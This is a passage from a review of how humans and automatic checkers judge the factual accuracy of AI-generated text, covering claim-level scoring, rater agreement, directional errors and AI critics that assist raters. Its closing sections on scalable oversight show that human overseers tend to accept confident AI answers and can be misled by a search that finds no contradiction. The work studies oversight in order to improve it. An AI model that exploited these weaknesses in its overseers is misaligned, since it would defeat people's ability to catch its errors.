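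ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. All three systems made more errors later in a biography, so a rater who checks only the opening will overestimate the biography's accuracy. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation didn't help identify which sentences were supported.

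The labelling cost about $4 per biography, and three biographies took roughly 25 minutes, according to O'Connor's slides. To save that expense, Min and colleagues built automatic checkers and compared them with the human labels. On ChatGPT's biographies, a checker based on ChatGPT identified unsupported claims better than one based on the smaller LLaMA model. Yet the ChatGPT checker's estimate of the FActScore was 6.8 points too high, while the LLaMA checker's was off by 0.4. Most of the ChatGPT checker's mistakes were unsupported claims that it accepted. The LLaMA checker made more mistakes, but it wrongly rejected claims as well as wrongly accepting them, so the errors largely cancelled out.

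### Do smaller units help raters agree?

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared claim-sized judgements with overall scores on the same 120 summaries, some of science fiction stories and others of biomedical articles. For the overall score, three raters judged how faithful the whole summary was to its source. For the claim-sized judgements, three raters marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses.

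When raters checked one claim at a time instead of giving an overall score, the typical spread between them on the story summaries fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 on a 100-point scale. For the biomedical summaries it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers had stopped the models from copying long phrases. Part of this gain comes from averaging many yes-or-no decisions. Raters also don't have to decide whether a decent summary deserves 70 or 85. The overall scores for the stories came from an earlier study, so that comparison is less direct. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

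Judging every clause takes more work than giving one overall score, so Krishna and colleagues calculated what would happen if each rater judged only a random half of the clauses. The resulting scores ranked the summaries much as the full scores did (rank correlation 0.78 to 0.89), but the spread between raters grew by 30 to 40%. For the stories, that spread was still far below the spread of the overall scores. For the biomedical articles, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer produced a larger spread than giving one overall score. Giving each rater a different sample worked better than giving everyone the same one.

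### Who did what: questions smaller than a claim

Even a short claim can contain a true part and a false part. One news report in a test set was about a 25-year-old man who had died in Swansea. Tests confirmed he had measles, but doctors had not established why he died. A model's summary stated he "died of measles". A rater can mark that claim as unsupported, but the mark doesn't show whether the problem is the death or only the cause.

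*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) presents QASemConsistency, a method that breaks each sentence into short question-and-answer pairs about who did what, when, where and how. For example, a source may support "Who died? A man" but not "How did someone die? From measles." Software writes the pairs, and raters first check whether the people, places and things in the answers appear in the source. If the source never mentions a woman, every pair with "a woman" as its answer fails at once. Raters then judge the remaining pairs, grouped by verb.

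Cattan and colleagues had three trained crowd workers judge each of 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and search engine answers. For 27% of the verbs, some pairs were supported and others were not, so a label on the whole sentence would have hidden this difference. Agreement between workers, corrected for chance, was between 0.67 and 0.79, compared with 0.58 for sentence labels and 0.35 for word labels in earlier datasets. The comparison is loose because the texts differed and Cattan's workers received personal feedback throughout.

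A direct comparison on 74 news summaries gives better evidence. Earlier raters had highlighted the unsupported words in each summary. The new raters found unsupported pairs in ten summaries that the earlier raters had judged fully correct. The researchers reread those ten and found errors in seven. Two others were debatable, and the new raters were wrong about one. One of the seven stated that the United States had suspended talks meant "to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, while the source described talks meant to sustain one.

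A rater can skim past such a word when highlighting errors, but not when answering a question about why the talks took place. Highlighting also produces doubtful marks. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 marks that people had made to flag errors in texts generated from data, and judged only 45.3% of them correct.

### Evidence that raters don't find

Checking a single claim can still require a long search, because a rater can confirm it from one passage but may have to read everything to reject it. Of 30 PerplexityAI claims that FActScore's checkers had labelled unsupported, seven could be rejected only after reading the person's entire Wikipedia page and finding no support for them. The checkers were wrong about three others, typically because the evidence was on a different page. For example, the evidence that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* is in Wikipedia's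 article about the newspaper.

Highlighting the relevant passages barely helped raters in LongEval's test. They judged clauses from story summaries, half of which the researchers had altered to make them false. Raters were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the passages by hand. Highlights sped up the first few clauses, but after that raters knew the story well enough to find the relevant passages themselves. Most said they had needed to read the whole source anyway, and almost all used the search function, especially when a clause looked wrong.

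A majority vote will miss a supported claim if most raters give up before they find the evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) instead let a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" override "not enough information". Three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and each recorded the passage behind any "supported" or "refuted" verdict. If each of three people has a 50% chance of finding the passage, a majority will find it half the time, but at least one will find it 87.5% of the time. However, one person's misreading can also override two colleagues who were right to find nothing, although checking the recorded passage can catch this mistake.

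When two new annotators received the claim together with the recorded passage, both agreed with the original label on 94% of 50 claims. Judging a passage is apparently much easier than finding it. Searching also raises the cost. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim, with up to ten candidate web pages to read for each. FActScore's checkers worked mainly from one Wikipedia page, at 10 to 15 cents per claim. At $7.50 per claim, checking a 35-claim answer would cost about $260.

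### When raters and automatic checkers disagree

If people overlook evidence, a disagreement between a person and a machine doesn't show which of them is wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues had four models check 1,749 human-labeled claims from 14 datasets. The models followed the instructions from SAFE, an automatic claim checker that Wei and colleagues published in 2024. At least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of the claims.

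Other models then screened the disputed cases and kept the 344 in which the dissenting model's reasoning looked complete and sound. The researchers read these cases themselves, spending about four minutes on each. The human label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the remaining 159 had no clear answer.

That comparison between people and machines is unfair. The screening removed the roughly half of disputes in which the model had argued badly, and nobody reread them. The researchers also saw the model's reasoning while they judged, which could have drawn them towards its answer. The results do show that human labels are an imperfect answer key. After the researchers corrected the mistakes and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, fell from second place to fifth.

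The ambiguous cases often depended on what the rater knew or how strictly the rater judged. A rater who doesn't know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United can't see that a sentence about United supports a claim about the Red Devils. Similarly, about 70% of the disagreements between FActScore's checkers concerned debatable claims, such as whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" because he had produced one music video. Outright mistakes accounted for 21%.

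### What splitting loses

The share of supported claims doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Deleting Curie's place of death would raise her biography's score from 87.5% to 100%. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that covers her removal from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. They recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refused requests beside the score, since a model can improve its FActScore by writing less.

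Claims that are each accurate can also mislead when read together. A summary of a drug trial might correctly report that most patients felt better but omit that just as many felt better on the placebo. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a limitation, because readers infer more than the statements strictly support. It adds that splitting a text may keep each part true but lose what the whole implies.

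Splitting an answer into separate claims can lose some of its meaning. "She resigned after the audit" can become "She resigned" and "There was an audit", and both will pass even if she resigned before the audit. *VeriFact* (2025) therefore has a model look for incomplete and missing facts after the split, including lost relations of time and cause, and repair them before checking begins. In medical advice, an instruction such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" is hard to verify because medical references don't phrase their content that way, according to *MedScore* (2025). A claim that appears twice also counts twice, which can raise or lower the score.

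Equal weighting is a problem even when the split is perfect. If someone asks where Curie died, the one wrong claim is the answer, and the biography still scores 87.5%. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured this with 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each, then produced one version without the most important fact and another with that fact falsified. In one case it changed Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux. It also sorted the claims by importance to the question. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

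| Measure | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, all counted equally | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Supported claims, vital ones only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital facts from the reference documents that the answer contained | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

When all claims had equal weight, a false answer to the question lowered the score by about six points, and a missing answer didn't lower it at all. Counting only vital claims exposed the falsehoods but not the omissions, which the checker could detect only with a separate list of what a good answer should contain. The strictest measure flagged 90% of the falsified answers but also 45% of the untouched ones. Some of the untouched answers may have contained errors, and since GPT-4o did the writing, altering, sorting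 and checking, its mistakes could affect every row.

Weighting claims also requires deciding which ones matter, which is easy for "How many planets are there?" and much harder for "Tell me about George Washington". When Niwa and colleagues had people decide, only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and most of the rest were supplementary. An unweighted score for such answers therefore mainly reflects the background information. All six models they tested as checkers were also less accurate on the claims that directly answered the question.

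### What counts as a hallucination?

Researchers often call unsupported claims "hallucinations", but they don't agree on what the word covers. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Most compared the output with the model's input text. Seven papers compared it with outside knowledge, and in 11 it was unclear what raters should compare it with.

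The choice of source can reverse a verdict. ChatGPT correctly named a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention, so FActScore's checkers had to mark the claim as unsupported, although a web search confirmed it. Min and colleagues looked up 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found that the web confirmed 3 of them. Verdicts can also depend on the date. Niwa and colleagues gave every label a reference date because the answers to 46% of their questions could change.

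Definitions also differ on omissions. One medical study in the survey counted missing information as hallucination if it could lead to errors in treatment, whereas measures like FActScore do not count it. Raters in another study had to give a 1 "if there is one stuff that is not correct", a rule that nearly every long answer would fail. Five evaluations gave no definition, and only six showed raters examples.

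Readers usually can't tell whether the raters understood the task in the same way. Of the 64 evaluations, 27 didn't report how much the raters agreed, 20 reported high agreement and 15 reported medium agreement. Only two reported low agreement, and Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers who found low agreement tended not to report it.

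## Directional factual errors: rose or fell, helps or harms

A directional factual error is a statement that gets the direction of a change, effect or result wrong. A summary might state that unemployment rose when it fell, that a drug helps when it harms, or that the home team won when it lost. The term is a descriptive label, not a category in any standard scheme. One wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence without making it read less smoothly, so raters can't detect the error from the style.

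These errors should nevertheless be among the easier ones for people to catch. To check "Unemployment fell between March and June", a rater can compare two figures in an official table and see whether unemployment rose, fell or stayed the same, unless the table doesn't cover those months. The rater knows which word to check and doesn't have to judge the whole answer. It is much harder to judge whether an argument that a tax cut lowered unemployment is sound, because the rater has to consider other causes, evidence the writer left out and whether each step follows. Two competent people may weigh these differently. Whether an answer is helpful also depends on who asked and why.

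Having few possible answers also makes guessing more successful. A rater who knows the answer to 60% of two-way questions and flips a coin for the rest will score 80%. Researchers usually correct agreement between raters for chance with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

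### Wrong words in basketball reports

Sports reports are a convenient test because official statistics exist for every game. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three crowd workers mark the errors in 21 basketball reports that neural networks had written from game data. The reports averaged 289 words, and the workers could look up the real statistics online. The paper's worked example includes the false claim that the Memphis Grizzlies "out-scored the Suns 59-42" in a strong first half, when the Suns actually led 52–46.

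Raters put each error into one of six categories, and the table gives the four largest. Its last column counts every case in which all three raters marked an error, even if they labelled it differently.

| Category | Example | Errors | All three chose the same category | All three marked an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "59" instead of 46 | 184 | 67% | 77% |
| Name | "Monday" instead of Wednesday | 105 | 71% | 80% |
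| Word | "out-scored" for a team that was behind | 80 | 36% | 66% |
| Context | A true statement that implies a player was on the other team | 19 | 37% | 53% |

The Word category includes directional errors, such as "out-scored", or "on the road" for a team about to play at home. It also covers many other errors, including "strong", which is a matter of opinion, and "double-double", a technical term for reaching ten or more in exactly two statistics.

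The 36% is therefore weak evidence of how well people recognise a wrong direction. Much of the disagreement was also about labels. In 24 of the 80 cases, the third rater marked the error but put it in another category, most often Number, or in none. Raters noticed wrong words less often than wrong numbers, by 11 points rather than 31.

Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, divided the 334 Word errors in a larger set of 60 reports into words with clear definitions, such as "out-scored", and words with fuzzy ones, such as "strong". The word most often wrong was "led", with 40 errors. It looks directional, but its meaning depends on the measure. If one player has 25 points and nothing else, and a teammate has 22 points, 10 rebounds and 10 assists, either could be said to have led the team. Raters usually, but not always, agreed when "led" was wrong. A directional claim is easy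 to check only if it is clear what went up, or who was ahead and on what measure.

Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, divided word errors into objective and subjective ones in their annotation scheme. They marked 3,312 errors in 180 reports by two models from 2024, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Llama made 1.35 objective and 0.31 subjective word errors per 100 words, and Qwen made 1.25 and 0.61. The objective category includes directional errors, such as saying a team "cut the deficit" when the gap had not narrowed, but it also includes errors such as calling a turnover a rebound, so these rates don't measure directional errors alone.

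### How many wrong directions do people catch?

No study appears to have measured how accurately people catch directional errors as a class. The closest is the basketball study, *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023), which reports how many errors of all kinds its raters found.

A single rater found 82 to 87% of the errors on the final list, and any two raters together found 96 to 98%. The rule for making the list inflates these figures, because an error was included only if at least two of the three raters had found it. Any pair of raters was therefore almost certain to include someone who had found a given error, and the average for single raters could hardly have been below 67%. Errors that all three raters missed are not on the list, so they don't lower the figures.

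A second test avoids this problem. To keep raters alert, Thomson and colleagues planted 355 errors in 40 reports by human writers. They changed names and numbers, and replaced words, usually with opposites, such as "win" with "loss", but in a few cases with different technical terms. Of the planted errors, 94% were caught by at least two of the three raters, which corresponds to each rater catching about 85% if they worked independently.

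The researchers did not break down the 94% by type. If a third of the planted errors were wrong words, and the majority missed only errors of that type, at least two raters would have caught about 82% of the wrong words. That is reasonable evidence that careful people notice most simple reversals when they have the statistics in front of them.

However, these workers were unusually careful. Of the 18 who attempted the 2020 study's qualifying test, ten made no effort and only four passed. The three who did the work all followed basketball, earned about $20 an hour and spent roughly 25 minutes on each report. The planted errors were also deliberately simple. A reversal that depends on a calculation, or on a statistic from another game, would be harder to find.

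Software detected wrong numbers more reliably than wrong words. In a 2021 competition to detect the errors, the best fully automatic entry found 78% of Number errors and 51% of Word errors. Of the 84 errors that all three automatic entries missed, 26 involved a comparison between two teams.

### Does the treatment work?

An error about whether a treatment helps or harms can affect how doctors treat patients. Cochrane, an international network of health researchers, publishes systematic reviews that each gather the trials on one clinical question and draw a conclusion. Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, trained models to write such conclusions from the trials' abstracts. Doctors compared each generated conclusion with the one in the Cochrane review and rated from 1 to 5 how well the key findings agreed.

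The ratings were unreliable. In a pilot on 50 summaries, a hired doctor and a doctor on the research team had a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.535. But the team had tried three candidates on these same summaries and kept the one who agreed with their colleague, which inflated the figure. The rejected candidates had given every summary a high score, including those that blatantly contradicted the review. On a new sample, the two doctors' kappa fell to 0.04, and one doctor's scores averaged 1.62 points higher than the other's.

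The researchers found that most of these disagreements were reasonable. Typically, the Cochrane authors had written that the evidence was unreliable but hinted at a small benefit, while the model mentioned only the unreliable evidence. One doctor could count that as agreement, and another could deduct points for the missing hint. A single score covers both the direction of the finding and the strength of the evidence, so Wallace and colleagues suggested separating the two.

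In *MS2*, DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) asked raters to judge only the direction of each summary's main finding. Raters labelled it as a positive effect, no effect, a negative effect or insufficient evidence, with a further label for summaries that were unreadable or gave no finding. Two raters agreed on 86% of 50 reviews, with a kappa of 0.76.

The generated summary had the same direction as the human one in only 67 of 133 cases, but reversals were rare. Of the 66 mismatches, only one turned a negative effect into a positive one, and none did the opposite. In 19 cases the model claimed a benefit where the human authors had found the evidence insufficient. A rater choosing only between "helps" and "harms" would miss these errors, so the options need to include "no effect" and "not enough evidence".

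The same data show why scoring systems by direction can be misleading. The human authors reported a positive effect in 82 of the 133 reviews, so a program that always wrote "the treatment works" would have matched them 62% of the time and beaten the model.

### Direction separated from everything else

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach to eight questions about each pair of summaries, one by a model and one from a Cochrane review. After two rounds of practice and discussion, two raters with undergraduate biomedical training judged 70 of the same pairs.

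| What raters judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of effect, human summary | 90% | 0.85 |
| Direction of effect, generated summary | 90% | 0.78 |
| Strength of the claim, human summary | 54% | 0.30 |
| Strength of the claim, generated summary | 90% | 0.77 |
| Fluency of the generated summary | 87% | 0.52 |
| Do the summaries cover the same treatment? | 77% | 0.60 |
| Do they cover the same patients? | 56% | 0.33 |
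| Do they cover the same outcome? | 36% | 0.24 |

Raters agreed on direction more than on anything else, although strength was almost as easy to judge in the generated summaries. One likely reason is that the models repeated stock phrases about insufficient evidence, whereas Cochrane authors hedge in more varied ways. A short list of options isn't enough by itself to produce agreement. Raters also chose from four options for patients and outcomes, but they had to decide whether two descriptions matched fully or only partly, and agreement was low.

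Wang and colleagues also asked five people which of two generated summaries "more accurately reflects" the human one. The question was about accuracy, so direction should have counted heavily. But the combined ranking of the six systems had almost no correlation with their ranking on direction (0.03), compared with 0.71 for fluency. The system that ranked last on direction came second in the combined ranking, and the one that ranked first on direction came fourth.

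Six systems are too few for precise correlations, and only one of the five people had biomedical training. Two of the five produced rankings that resembled the ranking for direction. Still, the comparison suggests that people can recognise the direction of a finding when asked about it, but give it little weight when choosing a winner.

### Contradictions and unsupported additions

A claim that gets the direction wrong usually contradicts the source, while other errors add something the source never mentions. In principle, contradictions should be easier to confirm, because the rater needs to find only one conflicting sentence and doesn't have to search the whole source.

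Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, used both labels for "hotel highlights", short phrases that a language model writes from a hotel's description to attract travellers. In data from an earlier study, 30 people judged each of 120 examples as having no error, an unsupported addition, a contradiction or both. After the researchers removed everyone who had missed one very obvious error, 19 to 22 judgements per example remained. The remaining raters still often disagreed about whether a highlight contained an unsupported addition, so the researchers used the share who saw an error as a measure of doubt instead of taking a majority vote.

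In a second study, Schmidtová and colleagues had 124 crowd workers highlight the faulty words and label them as incorrect (contradicting the description), misleading, or impossible to check. Only 24% passed both attention checks, one of which claimed that a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Experts reviewed 60 of the highlights and found no error in 32 of them. False alarms were more common with long descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked a claim as wrong when they couldn't quickly find the passage that supported it.

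The study doesn't report agreement on contradictions separately, so its results don't confirm that they are easier to judge. It shows that a short list of labels doesn't help people who don't read the source. A rater can easily answer a directional question only after finding the relevant passage, so a task designer can help by placing that passage beside the claim.

### Right or wrong, and why

Raters who check a direction also don't have to explain the mistake. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared the two tasks on AI solutions to mathematical word problems in eleven languages. Native speakers judged 179 solutions with the reference answer beside them. If the final answer was wrong, they also judged whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. Claude Sonnet 5 had already graded the same solutions.

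The people and the AI grader agreed on 98% of final answers (kappa 0.93) but on only 51% of the reasons (kappa 0.09). When a second native speaker for each language judged the reasons again, the two people agreed on 84% of the 121 solutions where both gave a definite answer (kappa 0.66), which suggests that people can judge reasons fairly reliably.

The instructions explained most of the difference. The AI grader had used a broader definition and searched each solution for several kinds of failure. When it received the human reviewers' exact instructions, its kappa with the second group of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same solutions. This suggests that people can agree fairly well on a reason if they have a narrow definition and a yes-or-no question. However, the reviewers had all seen the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading.

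Even with near-perfect agreement on final answers, reviewers made an error. One problem asked what percentage of a group of puppies had spots, and the Bengali and Chinese translations omitted that 702 of them did. The reference answer was still 89%, although the translated text supported 11%. Reviewers compared the models' answers with the reference and marked 11% as wrong. Checking against a reference makes judgments consistent, but they can still be wrong if the reference is wrong.

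### When the rater has to work out the direction

In most of the cases so far, the record stated the direction or required a comparison of two numbers. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults data from which they had to calculate the direction. The participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream for rashes and decided whether people who used it were more likely to get better or worse than people who did not.

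| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Patients who used the cream did worse than those who didn't, but participants saw only the counts, not the percentages in the last column, and the counts are misleading. More cream users improved only because there were more than twice as many of them (298 against 128). The results for cream users alone are also misleading. Three times as many of them got better as got worse (223 against 75), but among patients without the cream, five times as many got better as got worse.

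About 59% of participants chose the wrong answer to a directional question with two options and a complete record. Because most participants made the same error, a majority vote would have made wrong answers slightly more common. People who scored higher on a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, did better.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data about a gun ban. The rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. For half of the participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the same four numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

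Politics now affected the answers. Liberal Democrats were more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans when it showed that the ban increased it. This is confirmation bias in a task with a definite answer, and it was larger among the more numerate. Highly numerate partisans were an estimated 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues proposed that numerate people accept the answer that first seems right unless they dislike it, in which case they do the calculation.

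Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Kahan and Peters (2017) reported reproducing it in a new sample. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A Preregistered Replication of Motivated Numeracy*, did not clearly reproduce the larger bias among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. The claim that skill with numbers makes the bias worse is therefore doubtful. The simpler finding, that people answer less accurately when the right answer conflicts with their politics, has held up better and matters more for choosing raters.

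### Would percentages repair the task?

Kahan and colleagues showed everyone raw counts, so their experiment didn't test whether percentages would help. Percentages should at least remove the difficulty that led most people to the wrong answer in the skin-cream version. A rater who sees that 75% of users and 84% of non-users improved only has to compare two numbers. If Kahan's explanation is right, percentages should also reduce the political bias, because people would no longer choose whether to do the calculation.

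But the percentages would have to be the right ones. Of the 330 patients who improved, 68% had used the cream. That figure is accurate but makes the cream look effective, because it again reflects how many people were in each group. A person or program that prepares the record for raters can therefore introduce the same mistake before the raters begin.

Raters may still reject an unwelcome result when the table gives percentages. Someone who dislikes the finding on handguns might object that cities with a ban already differed from other cities before the ban. That can be a valid criticism of the study, but it doesn't affect whether a summary describes the table correctly. A designer can separate these questions by asking "In this table, did crime fall in a larger share of the cities with a ban?" instead of "Do handgun bans reduce crime?"

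### Right direction, wrong size or cause

A claim can pass a directional check and still mislead. In the cream trial, 25% of people who used the cream got worse, compared with 16% of those who didn't. "Most people who used the cream got worse" has the right direction but greatly exaggerates the effect. "The cream raised the risk of getting worse by half" and "the cream raised the risk by nine percentage points" describe the same result, but the first sounds more alarming.

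Both sentences also present the cream as the cause. That would be a fair conclusion if the researchers had randomly assigned patients to the two groups. If patients had chosen for themselves, those with the worst rashes might have been the most likely to use the cream, and the same table would be no evidence of harm. A rater can confirm the direction from the four numbers but needs to know how the study was done to judge whether the cream was the cause.

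## AI help for raters: critiques, explanations and research guides

Designers made the tasks described so far easier by narrowing the question. Another approach keeps the question the same and gives the rater help from an AI system, which can point out possible faults in an answer, explain its own verdict, gather sources or suggest what to look up.

A critique gives the rater a possible flaw to check, which is easier than searching for one. Without help, a rater reviewing a summary of a long story has to compare all of the summary with all of the story, and can't be certain of having found every flaw. Given a critique that the summary omits that the story takes place inside a video game, the rater only has to check that point. But critiques also introduce a new kind of mistake, because the rater may accept one that is wrong. They also don't help the rater find flaws they leave out.

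### Critiques of summaries and programs

OpenAI researchers first tested model-written critiques on summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3-style models to criticise such summaries. Raters then listed every fault they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt or edit them.

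Raters with help reported about 50% more faults. Some of those faults could have been imaginary, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and then judge the criticisms of those summaries.

| Summaries with a hidden flaw | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
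| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

AI help barely changed the share of criticisms that were valid, but raters wrote more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Even with help, raters missed the hidden flaw more than half the time. The model's critiques were less helpful than human-written ones, and the model was better at recognising a flawed answer than at explaining the flaw.

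McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. To get programs with known faults, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other programmers from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They typically spent about 50 minutes on a program and could run it, yet CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers thought this was mainly because the human reviews were short. They also cited gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

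They also compared people alone, CriticGPT alone and both together on errors that earlier raters had found in ChatGPT's ordinary output. People working alone missed serious problems most often, but made the fewest trivial complaints and reported the fewest nonexistent bugs. CriticGPT was more thorough but made more trivial and false complaints. People who started from its critique were about as thorough as the model, and their rate of such complaints fell between the other two. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered what the model had found. Compared with critiques by people alone, judges preferred the joint critiques 60% of the time and CriticGPT's own critiques 63% of the time.

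Critiques can also show which answers to review again. CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some reviewers may also have accepted a mistaken objection.

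In one test by McAleese and colleagues, critiques did not significantly help programmers identify which of two solutions to a hard problem worked. The programmers had 20 minutes and could not run the code. This test measured whether people reached the right verdict, while the others measured the quality of the critiques. The researchers suspected that the bugs were too hard for the critic, because ChatGPT had taken many attempts to produce a working solution. OpenAI still announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was beginning to bring such critics into its RLHF rating work.

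A rater can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a rater who rejects a faulty proof because of a harmless step is right by luck and may misjudge the next proof. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of such methods check the verdict but rarely whether the judge found the real flaw. Their datasets mark the actual errors in long solutions, so researchers can test for both.

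### Research after the AI has answered

A critic directs the rater's attention to possible errors, but often the rater sees only the AI's answer and has to decide whether to believe it. Two biases then make a fair check harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, and a rater who has just read a confident answer may already believe it.

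Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether an AI system could guide people through such a check. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers. Few participants could answer from their own knowledge, because the questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language.

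For each question, participants first gave the probability that each answer was correct. They then read an answer by a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly. Half of the participants also received research guidelines, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer. All participants then gave new probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI, and gave final probabilities.

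| Final accuracy | With guidelines | Without guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 73% | 74% |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. The guidelines appeared to do slight harm in the first wave, but the effect did not appear in the second, and Recchia and colleagues had not planned to analyse the waves separately. A person who did no research and accepted every answer from GPT-4 would score 75%. Neither group beat that score, even though participants did about 16 hours of research each.

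Still, participants in both groups gave GPT-4's answer a higher probability after the research than before, even when it was wrong. The rise was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative. Participants given the guidelines trusted the wrong answers as much as the other group did and were somewhat less sure of the right ones.

### How a search can confirm a mistake

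Participants' accounts suggest how this happened. Many treated finding no evidence against the answer as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another couldn't follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI because "more often than not, AI is correct".

Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, an answer that survives the search is right about 79% of the time (0.75 divided by 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), which justifies only slightly more confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 63%, because the search exposes some of them completely,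 but in the experiment it rose.

The guidelines could have improved the searches, but most of the guidelines were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that 39% of the guidelines were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Recchia and colleagues add that the guidelines gave people more to think about, and may have led them to work through a list mechanically when they should have been questioning the answer.

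Confirmation bias fits these results well but isn't the only possible cause. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so we can't tell what people would have concluded without it. The evidence for a rise in misplaced confidence also comes from only 12 questions. If the web pages a layperson finds about hearsay evidence happen to support the wrong answer, even an open-minded reader would be misled.

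Recchia and colleagues caution that their result shows little about scalable oversight (methods intended to let people judge AI output they couldn't judge unaided) in general. They tested simple forms of help, two-option questions and people without expertise. Experts might do better, as might people given easier questions or stronger methods, such as a debate between two AI systems. The researchers recommend that anyone testing a scalable oversight method compare it with simply accepting the AI's answer.

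### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

That comparison also casts doubt on an earlier, more encouraging result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model while they answered difficult questions. People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. This looked like successful oversight, and Bowman's team suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

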